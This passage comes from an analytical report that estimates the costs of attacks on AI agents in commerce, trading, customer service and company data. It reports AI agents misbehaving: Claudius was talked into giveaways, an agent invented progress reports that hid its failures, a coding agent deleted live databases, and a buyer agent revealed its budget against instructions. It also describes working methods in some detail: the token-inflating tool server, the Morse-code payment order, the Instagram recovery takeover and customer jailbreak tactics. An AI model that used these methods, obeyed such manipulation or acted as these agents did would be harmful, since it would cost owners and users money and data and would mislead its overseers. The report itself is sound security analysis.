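In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured overpayment more directly. Agents running on nine models haggled over cars, electronics and property with real retail prices. The buyer's agent knew its budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The baseline was deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators. Compared with this baseline, weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and took in 7% to 14%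 less when selling to it.

Some agents broke their budget or price limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. The figures for GPT-4.1 were about 2% and 1%. A business that ran its sales on a small model to save money could lose far more on the sales than it saved.

Several models even paid more than the list price when their budget allowed it. Often the seller asked about the budget, and the buyer's agent revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. No hidden text or outside attacker was involved. The buyer overpaid, though people can disagree about whether the seller manipulated the agent or just bargained well.

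Newer studies suggest that these problems depend heavily on the model. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". But the study also found that agents don't exploit private information the way game theory predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers procurement contracts, found that more capable models achieve more of the possible gains from a deal. They also more reliably avoid contracts that would leave their own side worse off.

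### From success rates to expected losses

Each of these experiments covers only part of the path from an attack to a loss. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, draws on 142 papers, protocol documents and other sources to map the whole path. It divides the threats into five areas: the integrity of the agent, the authorisation of transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation and legal compliance. It also describes 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system can get past another part's defences and cause harm there.

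The attacks on AP2 follow this pattern, starting in the agent's reasoning and ending in the payment system. The negotiation results fall mostly under the category of trust between agents. Mao and colleagues mark three of the 12 routes as more speculative because fewer works demonstrate them directly.

Their survey focuses mainly on agents that don't need a person's approval for each transaction. StakeBench comes close to those conditions because its users hand over the task and leave, whereas the user in the basketball-shoe experiment still has to approve the cart. StakeBench is therefore the better guide to what could happen when companies let agents buy unsupervised.

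To estimate its expected loss from attack success rates, a company also needs to know how often its agent will meet an attack. Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month at $50 each, and half the attacks it meets succeed. If one order in 1,000 meets an attack, the company loses about $25 a month. If one in ten does, it loses $2,500. The experiments can't narrow this range, because the researchers chose where to put the attacks and kept only those that suited the test. Payment attacks have been found on live websites, so the true frequency isn't zero.

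Experiments with simulated money also leave out the banks. StakeBench's shop has no real payment system, and Aviv and colleagues exclude processing by card networks and card issuers from their analysis. A bank might stop a transfer to an unfamiliar account or recover the money later. It would have less reason to question a valid card payment to an ordinary shop for the wrong headphones, so fraud checks probably reduce losses from such transfers much more than losses from wrong purchases.

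Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and no one seems to have published a repeat of StakeBench on the models of late 2026. Newer models may well resist the planted reviews better, as Sonnet 4.5 resisted the deceptive descriptions in Microsoft's market. But they are also better at navigating websites, which can help the attacker. When Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at the planted review, one attack succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 71% when the agent had to get there from the homepage. The gap seems to come from runs in which the agent failed before it reached the review. A more capable agent will fail less often on the way, so it could be easier to rob unless it has also become better at ignoring the planted review.

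## Experiments with agents that serve customers, trade and handle company data

Losses from customer service agents should give companies the clearest reason to invest in security. A company whose own agent grants refunds pays for every mistake itself, while one that sells a shopping agent can leave most of the losses to its users. Trading agents and agents that handle company records also put their owners' money and data at risk, but successful attacks on them don't always cost much, and in some experiments the victim even profited.

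### Customers who ask for too much

Zhang's December 2025 benchmark has ten scripts for each of ten services: an airline, a hotel, a bank, a car dealer, an online shop, an electronics retailer, a second-hand marketplace, a housing site, a games store and a patient portal. In one script, a hotel guest claims to be the regional manager and asks for a suite upgrade. In another, an airline passenger tells the model to switch to an "Operations Override" and waive a fare difference. In some scripts, the user asks for data instead of money, such as a patient's full medical record.

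The scripts use five tactics. The success rates below are averages over five models, adjusted for differences between services and judges.

| Tactic | What the customer does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds pressure, nonsense text or a link to the request | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims to be a manager or another authority | 12.3% |
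| Obfuscation | Encodes or disguises the request | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the model to forget its rules | 10.2% |

The attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek v3.2, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14%, GPT-4o at 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 6.5%. GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Success rates varied even more between services. About 56% of the attacks on the airline succeeded, compared with 28% on the hotel and only 2% to 6% on the patient portal, the housing site and the marketplace.

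Each service had only ten scripts, so the airline's result may reflect those scripts more than anything about airlines. The airline model's instructions also told it to be agreeable and follow all airline policies but didn't state the fare rules, so it had nothing to check a request against.

No money moved in any of these tests, because the models had no tools. Two AI judges scored each model's first reply from 0 to 5, and Zhang counted 4 or 5 as a success. A reply could get a 4 for agreeing to the request even if it admitted that the model had no access to carry it out. A real refund agent would also have to call the refund tool, and the software behind it might reject a refund on a non-refundable ticket. But a real customer can keep arguing after the first refusal. The success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often an attack would obtain a real refund.

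### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic ran an experiment with real money together with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. For about a month in 2025, they let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, into issuing numerous discount codes, and that other customers then used those discounts to negotiate lower prices. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it resumed within days.

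The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. In June 2025 Anthropic blamed the low prices on the agent's lack of research. Six months later it wrote that mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into selling at a loss. A company could therefore record the loss on the cubes as either an error or an attack. Claudius also made mistakes without being tricked, such as when it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

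Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the shop after newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, took over. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Another change was a second agent, the "CEO", which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the CEO wasn't much help, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

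Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation. The shop's results improved because of better models, ordinary business controls and a drop in attempts as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Fewer attempts mean a smaller L in the Gordon-Loeb model, so part of the improvement came from a change in the attackers' behaviour. Employees who kept trying still succeeded. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the CEO, and the agent ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new CEO.

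Wall Street Journal reporters tested Claudius, an AI agent running a shop in their newsroom. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried the Journal's account, reports that one reporter needed more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius to give its goods away temporarily. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which went to staff for free.

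The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, a summary of the Journal's story. The purchase limit didn't restrict prices, so it couldn't keep the shop from giving away its stock. Adding the CEO agent didn't stop the giveaways either. Reporters forged documents in which "the board" suspended the CEO's authority, and Futurism recounts that the CEO agent resisted at first but then let Claudius make everything free again. The reporters returned the PlayStation, and accounts of the final loss range from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

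By June 2026 Andon Labs had agents running whole shops and cafés. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. The letter seems to have supported a request for goods that Vendo was refusing anyway, so it's a poor test of whether forged papers could still win a discount. Vendo came closer to failing at its ordinary work, when it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything the night before the event.

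### A trading agent with the wrong instructions

An agent that trades stocks can lose more in a single decision than one that runs a vending machine. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents $5,000 in simulated money and replayed real October prices for about 100 large US stocks. In one test, they rewrote the agent's system prompt (its operator's standing instructions) so that it read market signals backwards. Its return for the month fell from 7.81% to 0.89%.

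The attack cut the agent's gain from about $390 to about $45. The agent also made 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point had almost all its money in a single stock. The simulation charged no trading fees, so the attack would have cost more in a real market.

An outsider normally can't rewrite a system prompt without first breaking into the operator's systems, and an attacker with that access might find it simpler to place orders directly. The result also depends on how the agent works. The agent that lost so much of its return chose its own tools and steps. A second type followed a fixed sequence of steps, and its return fell only from 0.91% to 0.57%, a difference of about $17.

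But the fixed sequence didn't protect the agent when Yan and colleagues falsified its view of its own holdings. It kept selling shares that it didn't have and lost 61% of its money as prices rose. When they gave the other agent false data showing that it didn't own a stock, it kept buying more. Its return rose to 9.83%, so its owner made an extra $100 even though the attacker had complete control over the agent's view of its account.

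Fake news is a more realistic attack for an outsider because it doesn't require access to the operator's systems. The agent that chose its own steps earned 11.59% for the month with genuine news added to its market data, but only 5.26% with a series of fabricated stories. The difference is about $316 on $5,000, nearly as much as the agent lost from the rewritten prompt.

### Why $16,000 of forced orders isn't a $16,000 loss

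*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) examined what an attacker could do with only a public post. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. Posts that gave it instructions changed its decision 14% of the time, while invented news did so 62% of the time. Two fake reports of about 30 words, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting fraud, worked every time on all 15 stocks. The arrest story stopped working when the researchers removed its named source or its signs of urgency.

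These posts manipulate the agent with false news rather than prompt injection, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would find none. The agent is following its owner's instructions to trade on the news.

Better models gave only partial protection. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials with five of the strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the fake stories when they came in a block marked as adversarial, and a test using only that format would have suggested it was immune, but it was misled by 46% of them when they looked like ordinary headlines.

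To measure the financial effect, Wang and Saxena ran the GPT-4o-mini agent through two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A fake story, which costs less than a cent to write, could make it place about $16,000 of orders. But a single story raised the final value of the victim's account by an average of only $30 if it encouraged buying and $125 if it encouraged selling.

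Buying $16,000 of shares swaps cash for shares worth about the same amount, so the owner hasn't lost $16,000. If the price then moves by 1%, the owner gains or loses $160. A false story contains no information about the future price, so the average result should be close to zero apart from trading costs.

The $16,000 goes to whoever sold the shares, not to the attacker. To profit, the attacker would have to buy shares first and sell them while the agents were pushing up the price, which takes capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena very roughly estimate the possible profit at $10 per agent. At that rate, one post would have to get 10,000 such agents to buy for the attacker to earn $100,000.

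Losses could be larger if many agents reacted at once, because they would drive up the price, overpay, and lose money when it fell back. The simulation can't show this, because it used historical prices that the agent's orders couldn't move. But human traders and older trading software have reacted at once to false news. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

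Repeating the fake news throughout the two months had a bigger effect on the single account. Agents pushed to buy finished $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, and those pushed to sell finished $309 worse off. In a falling market, these results would probably have been reversed. The buying campaign also made the account's worst fall from its peak about eight percentage points deeper.

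An investor who cares only about expected loss, like the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model, would therefore have little reason to pay for protection against an occasional false story. A pension fund with strict risk limits would have more reason to do so.

### A tool that runs up the bill

An attack can also cost money without changing the agent's answer at all. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attacker who controls a tool server, an outside program that agents call for a service such as looking something up. The attacker changes only the text that the server shows to the model. The attack has four steps:

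1. The agent calls the tool in the normal course of its work.
2. The server asks for two extra things with each call, a step number and a long list of numbers that the model has to write out in full.
3. The server replies that the job is in progress and asks for the next step. If the model shortens the list, the server asks for it again.
4. After a set number of steps, the server returns the genuine result and the agent finishes its task.

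Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack increased the agents' output and still left a correct answer in 76% to 96% of cases, so most users would have no reason to complain. Without the attack, the agents completed 84% to 100% of the tasks. Software that monitored the agents' behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacks.

Mistral Large had the largest increase, at 658-fold. Converting that into dollars here assumes that an agent handles 10,000 requests a month, that every request uses the malicious tool, and that output costs $10 per million tokens for all three models in the table.

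| Model | Output tokens per request, normal | Output tokens per request, attacked | Increase | Monthly cost, normal | Monthly cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | $9 | $5,726 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | $26 | $8,183 |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | $130 | $8,504 |

Mistral has the largest increase, 658-fold, because its normal output was only 87 tokens, while the attack produced tens of thousands of tokens on every model. It still has the smallest bill. An attacked request on Mistral costs about 57 cents, and if only one request in a hundred used the malicious tool, the monthly bill would be about $66. These figures leave out input tokens, which would add to the bill because the conversation gets longer with every call.

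A spending cap rarely stops this attack, but it limits the cost. With a cap of 5,000 output tokens per request, the attacked agent could cost at most $500 a month, though the cap would also cut off legitimate tasks that need more tokens. The company is at least sure to see this loss, because it appears on an invoice, but someone still has to work out that an attack caused it rather than a busy month.

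### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Some of the most harmful things an agent can do, such as leaking a file or putting a security hole in a program, have no obvious price. The largest set of recent tests that includes such actions comes from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

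The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used business and household tools, wrote software or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a planted message makes an email assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. The user would then see a normal summary of the inbox and miss the deadline.

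Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Companies could choose between these models at the same time, yet the rates differed 17-fold. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Opus in 13. Laboratories also publish their own test results, but here the same pool of participants attacked competing models in mostly the same scenarios. Three models that can't process images skipped the scenarios with a computer screen, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds. The co-authors included employees of several laboratories, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it less likely that anyone went easier on a particular company's models.

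General ability didn't explain much of the gap. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a hard science test, yet attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. ART, a public competition in 2025, had already found that a model's family and training mattered more for resistance than its general ability. ART covered only agents that use tools, not coding agents or those that operate a screen, and attackers didn't have to hide what they had done. The later contest was harder for attackers, so a lower success rate in 2026 wouldn't prove that agents had become safer.

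A comparison using the same attacks is better evidence of progress. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, the competition included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model may have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

Unlike most criminals, the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. An attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better.

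### What a success rate leaves out

The attack success rate depends on what the researchers divide by. In one project's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, 2.5% of the replayed attacks succeeded, and participants broke 35% of the scenarios. A company can't use any of these figures directly as its chance of a loss.

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 139 attempts. At 8.5%, it would take about eight. This calculation is rough because real attempts aren't independent, and in many of the scenarios every attack on Opus failed. But it suggests that much of the safer model's value comes from giving a company more time to notice and block the attacker. The company gets little of that benefit if it lets one customer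 make 139 attempts at a refund in an evening.

The rate also leaves out how much each success costs. For attacks that take money, a simple estimate of the loss is

loss = attempts × success rate × average amount taken × share not recovered + cost of the clean-up

These experiments mostly measure the second term. Nearly all the cost of a data leak is in the last term, because a company can sometimes recover a payment but can't take back a copied customer list. Real account takeovers also lead to clean-up bills, but the competition only recorded whether the agent took the harmful action.

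Suppose a company has two agents. The first can refund up to $50, and attacks on it succeed 26.5% of the time, the rate for DeepSeek in Zhang's benchmark. The second pays invoices, and attacks on it succeed only 0.5% of the time, but each success costs $48,000. If the company recovers nothing, a hundred attempts on the refund agent cost it at most about $1,300 on average, while a hundred on the invoice agent cost $24,000. A security team that ranked the agents by attack success rate would protect the refund agent first, even though attacks on the invoice agent cost the company far more.

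## Recorded attacks and the losses they caused

Criminals have attacked AI agents outside the laboratory, but few of those attacks have a confirmed cost in dollars. In the most widely reported case, attackers used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, and most of the known harm fell on the account holders. In another case, an attacker got a trading bot to send up to $200,000 in cryptocurrency, most of which was later returned.

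### The Instagram takeovers

Meta launched the support assistant in March 2026 for people who had lost access to their accounts and couldn't reach a human for help. It could trigger a password reset.

The attack took little skill. Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, describes a video in which an attacker requests a password reset, chooses to chat with the assistant and tells it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant then sends that address a one-time code, which the attacker uses to set a new password. The hackers behind the video said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message.

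Instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, attackers put pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and on that of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also took over the account of the beauty retailer Sephora. But the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Because Meta discovered the breach on the day the instructions spread, it may have learned of it from the publicity rather than from its own monitoring.

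The Maine listing puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, explains that the company counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners, so Meta called its count an upper bound, and SecurityWeek likewise reports that the full total could be smaller. But This Week in Security, a newsletter, presented the figure as a minimum, writing that Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people".

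The account holders lost control of their pages, and the attackers could have read their direct messages, birth dates and contact details. Meta wrote that it didn't know what information, if any, the attackers had looked at. Short usernames can also be resold. The hackers advertised the ones they had stolen and claimed they were worth more than half a million dollars, but that figure is their own estimate, not a record of sales.

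Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, got her account back in 5 to 10 minutes, but MacRumors (2026) reported that other users couldn't recover theirs through the AI assistant and had no way to speak to a person.

### A tricked assistant or a missing check

In its letter, Meta said the assistant had worked properly and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address supplied by the person requesting a reset matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent reset links to unfamiliar addresses instead of rejecting them. But security experts in Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) classed the attack as prompt injection.

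Meta had reason to prefer its own version, since a company can fix a bug more easily than a model that can be tricked. That version also differs slightly from the video, in which the assistant links the new address to the account before sending anything. But the public evidence favours Meta on the main point. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and faulted Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step.

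The attacker in the video didn't hide any instructions or tell the assistant to ignore its rules. A real owner who had lost access to an old email address would have typed almost the same message, so even a model that resisted every known injection couldn't have distinguished the two by their messages. Proof of identity had to come from outside the chat, and a check against the address on file would have stopped the attacker even if the assistant had accepted every claim in the chat. That check would also have blocked an owner who had lost access to the old address, which is part of why account recovery is hard to automate safely. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

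This was manipulation in the broad sense, but it is weak evidence of how much money companies lose to prompt injection. A company that bought a filter for malicious prompts in response would still have had the same vulnerability.

### What the breach cost Meta

Meta's letter describes the company's response but gives no cost for it. Meta switched off the assistant, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity before logging in again. It also began to review similar recovery systems across its platforms, and it had to notify users and state authorities. While the assistant was off, Meta lost whatever labour savings it had provided. The Maine listing shows that Meta didn't offer the victims identity-theft protection, which is a common expense.

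The largest possible cost is the fall in Meta's share price. Reuters reported that the incident unsettled investors and sent the shares down more than 5%. For a company of Meta's size, that is far more than any plausible clean-up bill. However, this is a paper loss to shareholders, and it may not last. Investors were already worried about Meta's plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure, so a single price movement isn't enough to tell how much of the fall the hack caused.

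If the hack did move Meta's share price, it did so because it reflected badly on Meta's judgement, not because money had left Meta's accounts, so the effect would count as reputational harm. The case therefore fits poorly with the claim that direct losses from agents give companies a stronger reason to invest in security than embarrassment does. Attackers abused an agent with real power, but the direct losses fell mostly on users, and the largest loss Meta may have suffered came from the publicity.

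### Morse code and a crypto wallet

The clearest case of an attacker persuading an agent to hand over money involved two bots on the social network X. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users' posts. Bankrbot is a trading bot that sends and swaps cryptocurrency on written command. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, and Grok's account had one.

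On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from that wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) describe roughly the same sequence:

1. The attacker reportedly sent the wallet a digital membership pass, which widened its power to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
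3. Grok's public reply contained the plain text, which was a payment order addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid command and sent the tokens.

The original post has disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, which makes it better documented than most losses of this kind.

The tokens were worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the remaining 20% would be discussed with the token's community. According to reports reviewed by CryptoSlate, the attacker may have kept some tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. If the attacker kept the whole 20%, the net loss was about $31,000 to $40,000.

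It is less clear who lost that money. According to 0xDeployer, the wallet is controlled by whoever controls Grok's X account, not by the staff of Bankr or xAI. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the DRB token among those harmed. Neither source reports a cash loss at xAI or Bankr, so even this well-documented theft may not have cost either company much directly.

Unlike Meta's attackers, this attacker disguised an instruction and relied on a model to pass it on, but the damage still depended on a missing control. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent one language model from passing a malicious command to another. The developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block. A list of approved recipients could also have stopped the transfer, and a spending limit could have reduced it, whatever Grok wrote.

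### Payment attacks without a confirmed loss

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two live campaigns that used hidden instructions on websites to make agents send payments or trust fake sites. The OECD's incident monitor classes them as having caused actual financial losses, but its entry, which an AI system wrote, gives no amount and names no victim. The campaigns are good evidence that criminals think some agents can be made to pay, but the entry doesn't confirm that any particular agent did.

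*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a demonstration attack at bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, that succeeded but caused no losses. Vissers and Van hamme's security company, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a test account with a carefully written transaction description. When the account's owner asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed the attacker's request to log in again as if it came from the bank.

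The assistant only needed to read transactions and answer questions, not move money, to deliver a phishing message (one that tricks people into giving up their login details). The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, so customers had more reason to believe it than an ordinary scam email.

Sending two-cent transfers to 10,000 customers would cost a thief €200. But to lose money, each customer would have to open the assistant, ask a suitable question and fall for the message, and the thief would have to get past the bank's other defences. Blue41 didn't measure any of these steps, so the demonstration can't be used to estimate losses.

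bunq already had guardrails in place. In Vissers and Van hamme's account, software easily caught a crude injection, while the successful text looked like ordinary transaction data when read by itself. Blue41 and bunq then checked together that the bank's changes had fixed the problem. Blue41 sells this kind of security work and so has an interest in showing that guardrails aren't enough, but bunq did at least get the warning before a criminal found the same weakness. A company that acts on such a warning spends money on agent security without having suffered any loss.

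### Accidents without an attacker

Collections of AI incidents contain many more cases than these, but a large share involved no attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, gathered for the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of these an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

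Halamish and Tokarev don't break down the other 156 cases, so these aren't necessarily attacks. Their categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, perhaps because some cases appear more than once. The table is therefore a rough guide to the kinds of harm they found.

| Kind of harm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | A coding agent wiped much of a user's hard drive after 40 minutes unattended |
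| Weak or bypassed access limits | 59 | A coding agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, between a user's trading wallets |
| Interrupted services or machines | 30 | An Amazon coding agent rebuilt part of a live system and caused a 13-hour outage |
| False or corrupted records | 23 | An agent invented progress reports that hid its failures |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 | A coding agent revealed secret keys stored on a developer's computer |
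| Money lost or wasted | 19 | A coding agent kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours |

Only 19 cases fall under financial harm, but cases in the other categories can cost more. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* identifies the agent as Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it hit a credential problem and issued a command that erased the live data and the backups. PocketOS took more than two days to recover, relying partly on a three-month-old copy. During that time its customers couldn't operate normally because their reservations had vanished.

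Nobody manipulated that agent, so the losses it caused don't belong in a total for attacks. They could still motivate the same spending, because requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes live data protects against both the agent's own mistakes and an attacker's instructions. If a company added this control after an accident, an analyst who looked only for earlier attacks would miss the reason.

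In some of these accidents, the money also never left the owner's accounts. The unauthorised transfer moved 1,446 USDT between the user's own wallets, but put it at risk because the second wallet was for trading futures.

### How incident lists miss losses and overstate them

Lists of incidents include only the cases that someone has made public. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions, because they either contained the problem quickly or never noticed it. Cyera sells data security and benefits if customers believe in a large hidden problem, but the reasoning is sound and the known cases support it. The Instagram breach went on for six weeks before Meta found it.

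Disclosure laws also affect which losses become public. Meta wrote to the attorneys general because outsiders might have seen people's personal information. Orion, the chemicals company that lost about $60 million to fraudulent wire transfers, told its investors because the loss was large enough to matter to them. A private manufacturer whose agent pays $48,000 to the wrong account may have neither reason to disclose the loss, and it can report the crime to the bank and the police without ever appearing in an AI incident list. The public record is therefore likely to be least complete for routine payment fraud, which should give companies the clearest financial reason to act.

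Recorded losses can also be too high when entries are counted carelessly. The Grok case shows this because the amount taken and the amount returned are both known. The AI Incident Database puts $200,000 in its headline and mentions only in the description that the attacker later returned or converted funds. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, another AI-generated entry, gives a value of $150,000 to $200,000 and omits the return. Anyone who added up such entries would count the theft at about five times the likely net loss.

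Counting the same incident more than once can also inflate a total. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. All three may have happened, but it is at least as likely that they are versions of one story. Lists of attacks also include ordinary security flaws. Cyera's examples include a Sears chatbot linked to the exposure of 3.7 million customer records, which outsiders could reach through a publicly accessible database or a similar connection, without tricking the chatbot.

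Rising counts are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That may be the cause, but journalists and users also became more likely to notice and report such failures as the tools became popular. The increase could therefore reflect a higher failure rate, wider use or closer attention.

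### Large claims and established benchmarks

Discussions of agent security also include far larger figures, such as claims that prompt injection cost businesses $2.3 billion in 2025 and that a manipulated procurement agent approved $5 million of orders. Neither should count as a recorded loss without a primary source. A source for the $2.3 billion figure would need to include a count of victims and a method for estimating their losses. The $5 million claim would need a named company, a court record or another document that an outsider can check.

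A comparison with ordinary payment fraud gives a reason for caution about the $2.3 billion. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about $2.77 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account to redirect payments. That total came from 21,442 complaints, or about $129,000 each. It relies on the victims' own figures and leaves out losses that nobody reported to the FBI.

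Losses of $2.3 billion would make prompt injection almost as costly as that long-established crime. Cyera's collection contains 344 verified cases over nearly three years, and more than half had no outside attacker. Incident lists miss many cases, so the low count doesn't disprove the claim. The FBI's total may also include unidentified agent fraud, since it has no separate category for payments sent by an AI agent. But the gap between the claimed losses and the recorded cases is wide enough to justify checking the calculation before repeating the $2.3 billion figure.

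Even if the incident happened as described, the $5 million is the value of the orders rather than the company's loss, as with the trading agent's forced orders. The company might cancel the orders before delivery, refuse to pay a false invoice or receive goods it can use or resell. If the supplier was fake and the company paid in full, the loss could approach $5 million.

IBM's annual estimate of the cost of a breach is the usual benchmark for losses from stolen data. The 2025 edition put the global average at $4.44 million, based on Ponemon Institute research at 600 breached organisations. The researchers interview staff and estimate the cost of detecting the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath and losing business. The figure is an average of estimates from selected organisations, not a total of audited losses, and it excludes the very largest breaches.

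IBM's average can't be used to estimate Meta's loss. Instagram's users can't easily take their followers to a competitor, so Meta may lose less business than a typical company in IBM's sample. A smaller company whose agent leaked a client's confidential files might lose the client and face costs closer to IBM's average, or large enough to put it out of business.

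## Who pays under contracts, payment rules and court decisions

When an agent is manipulated, the law may shift the loss from its owner to a shop or a bank, depending on how the money was transferred.

Suppose an agent buying furniture reads a web page where a criminal has planted instructions. The agent pays $10,000 to the criminal's fake shop, and no furniture arrives. The table shows who bears the loss under US rules.

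| How the agent paid | Who bears the loss first | What could shift it |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's credit card | The cardholder, who owes the charge | A dispute over undelivered goods, which moves the loss to the shop or the bank that handles its card sales |
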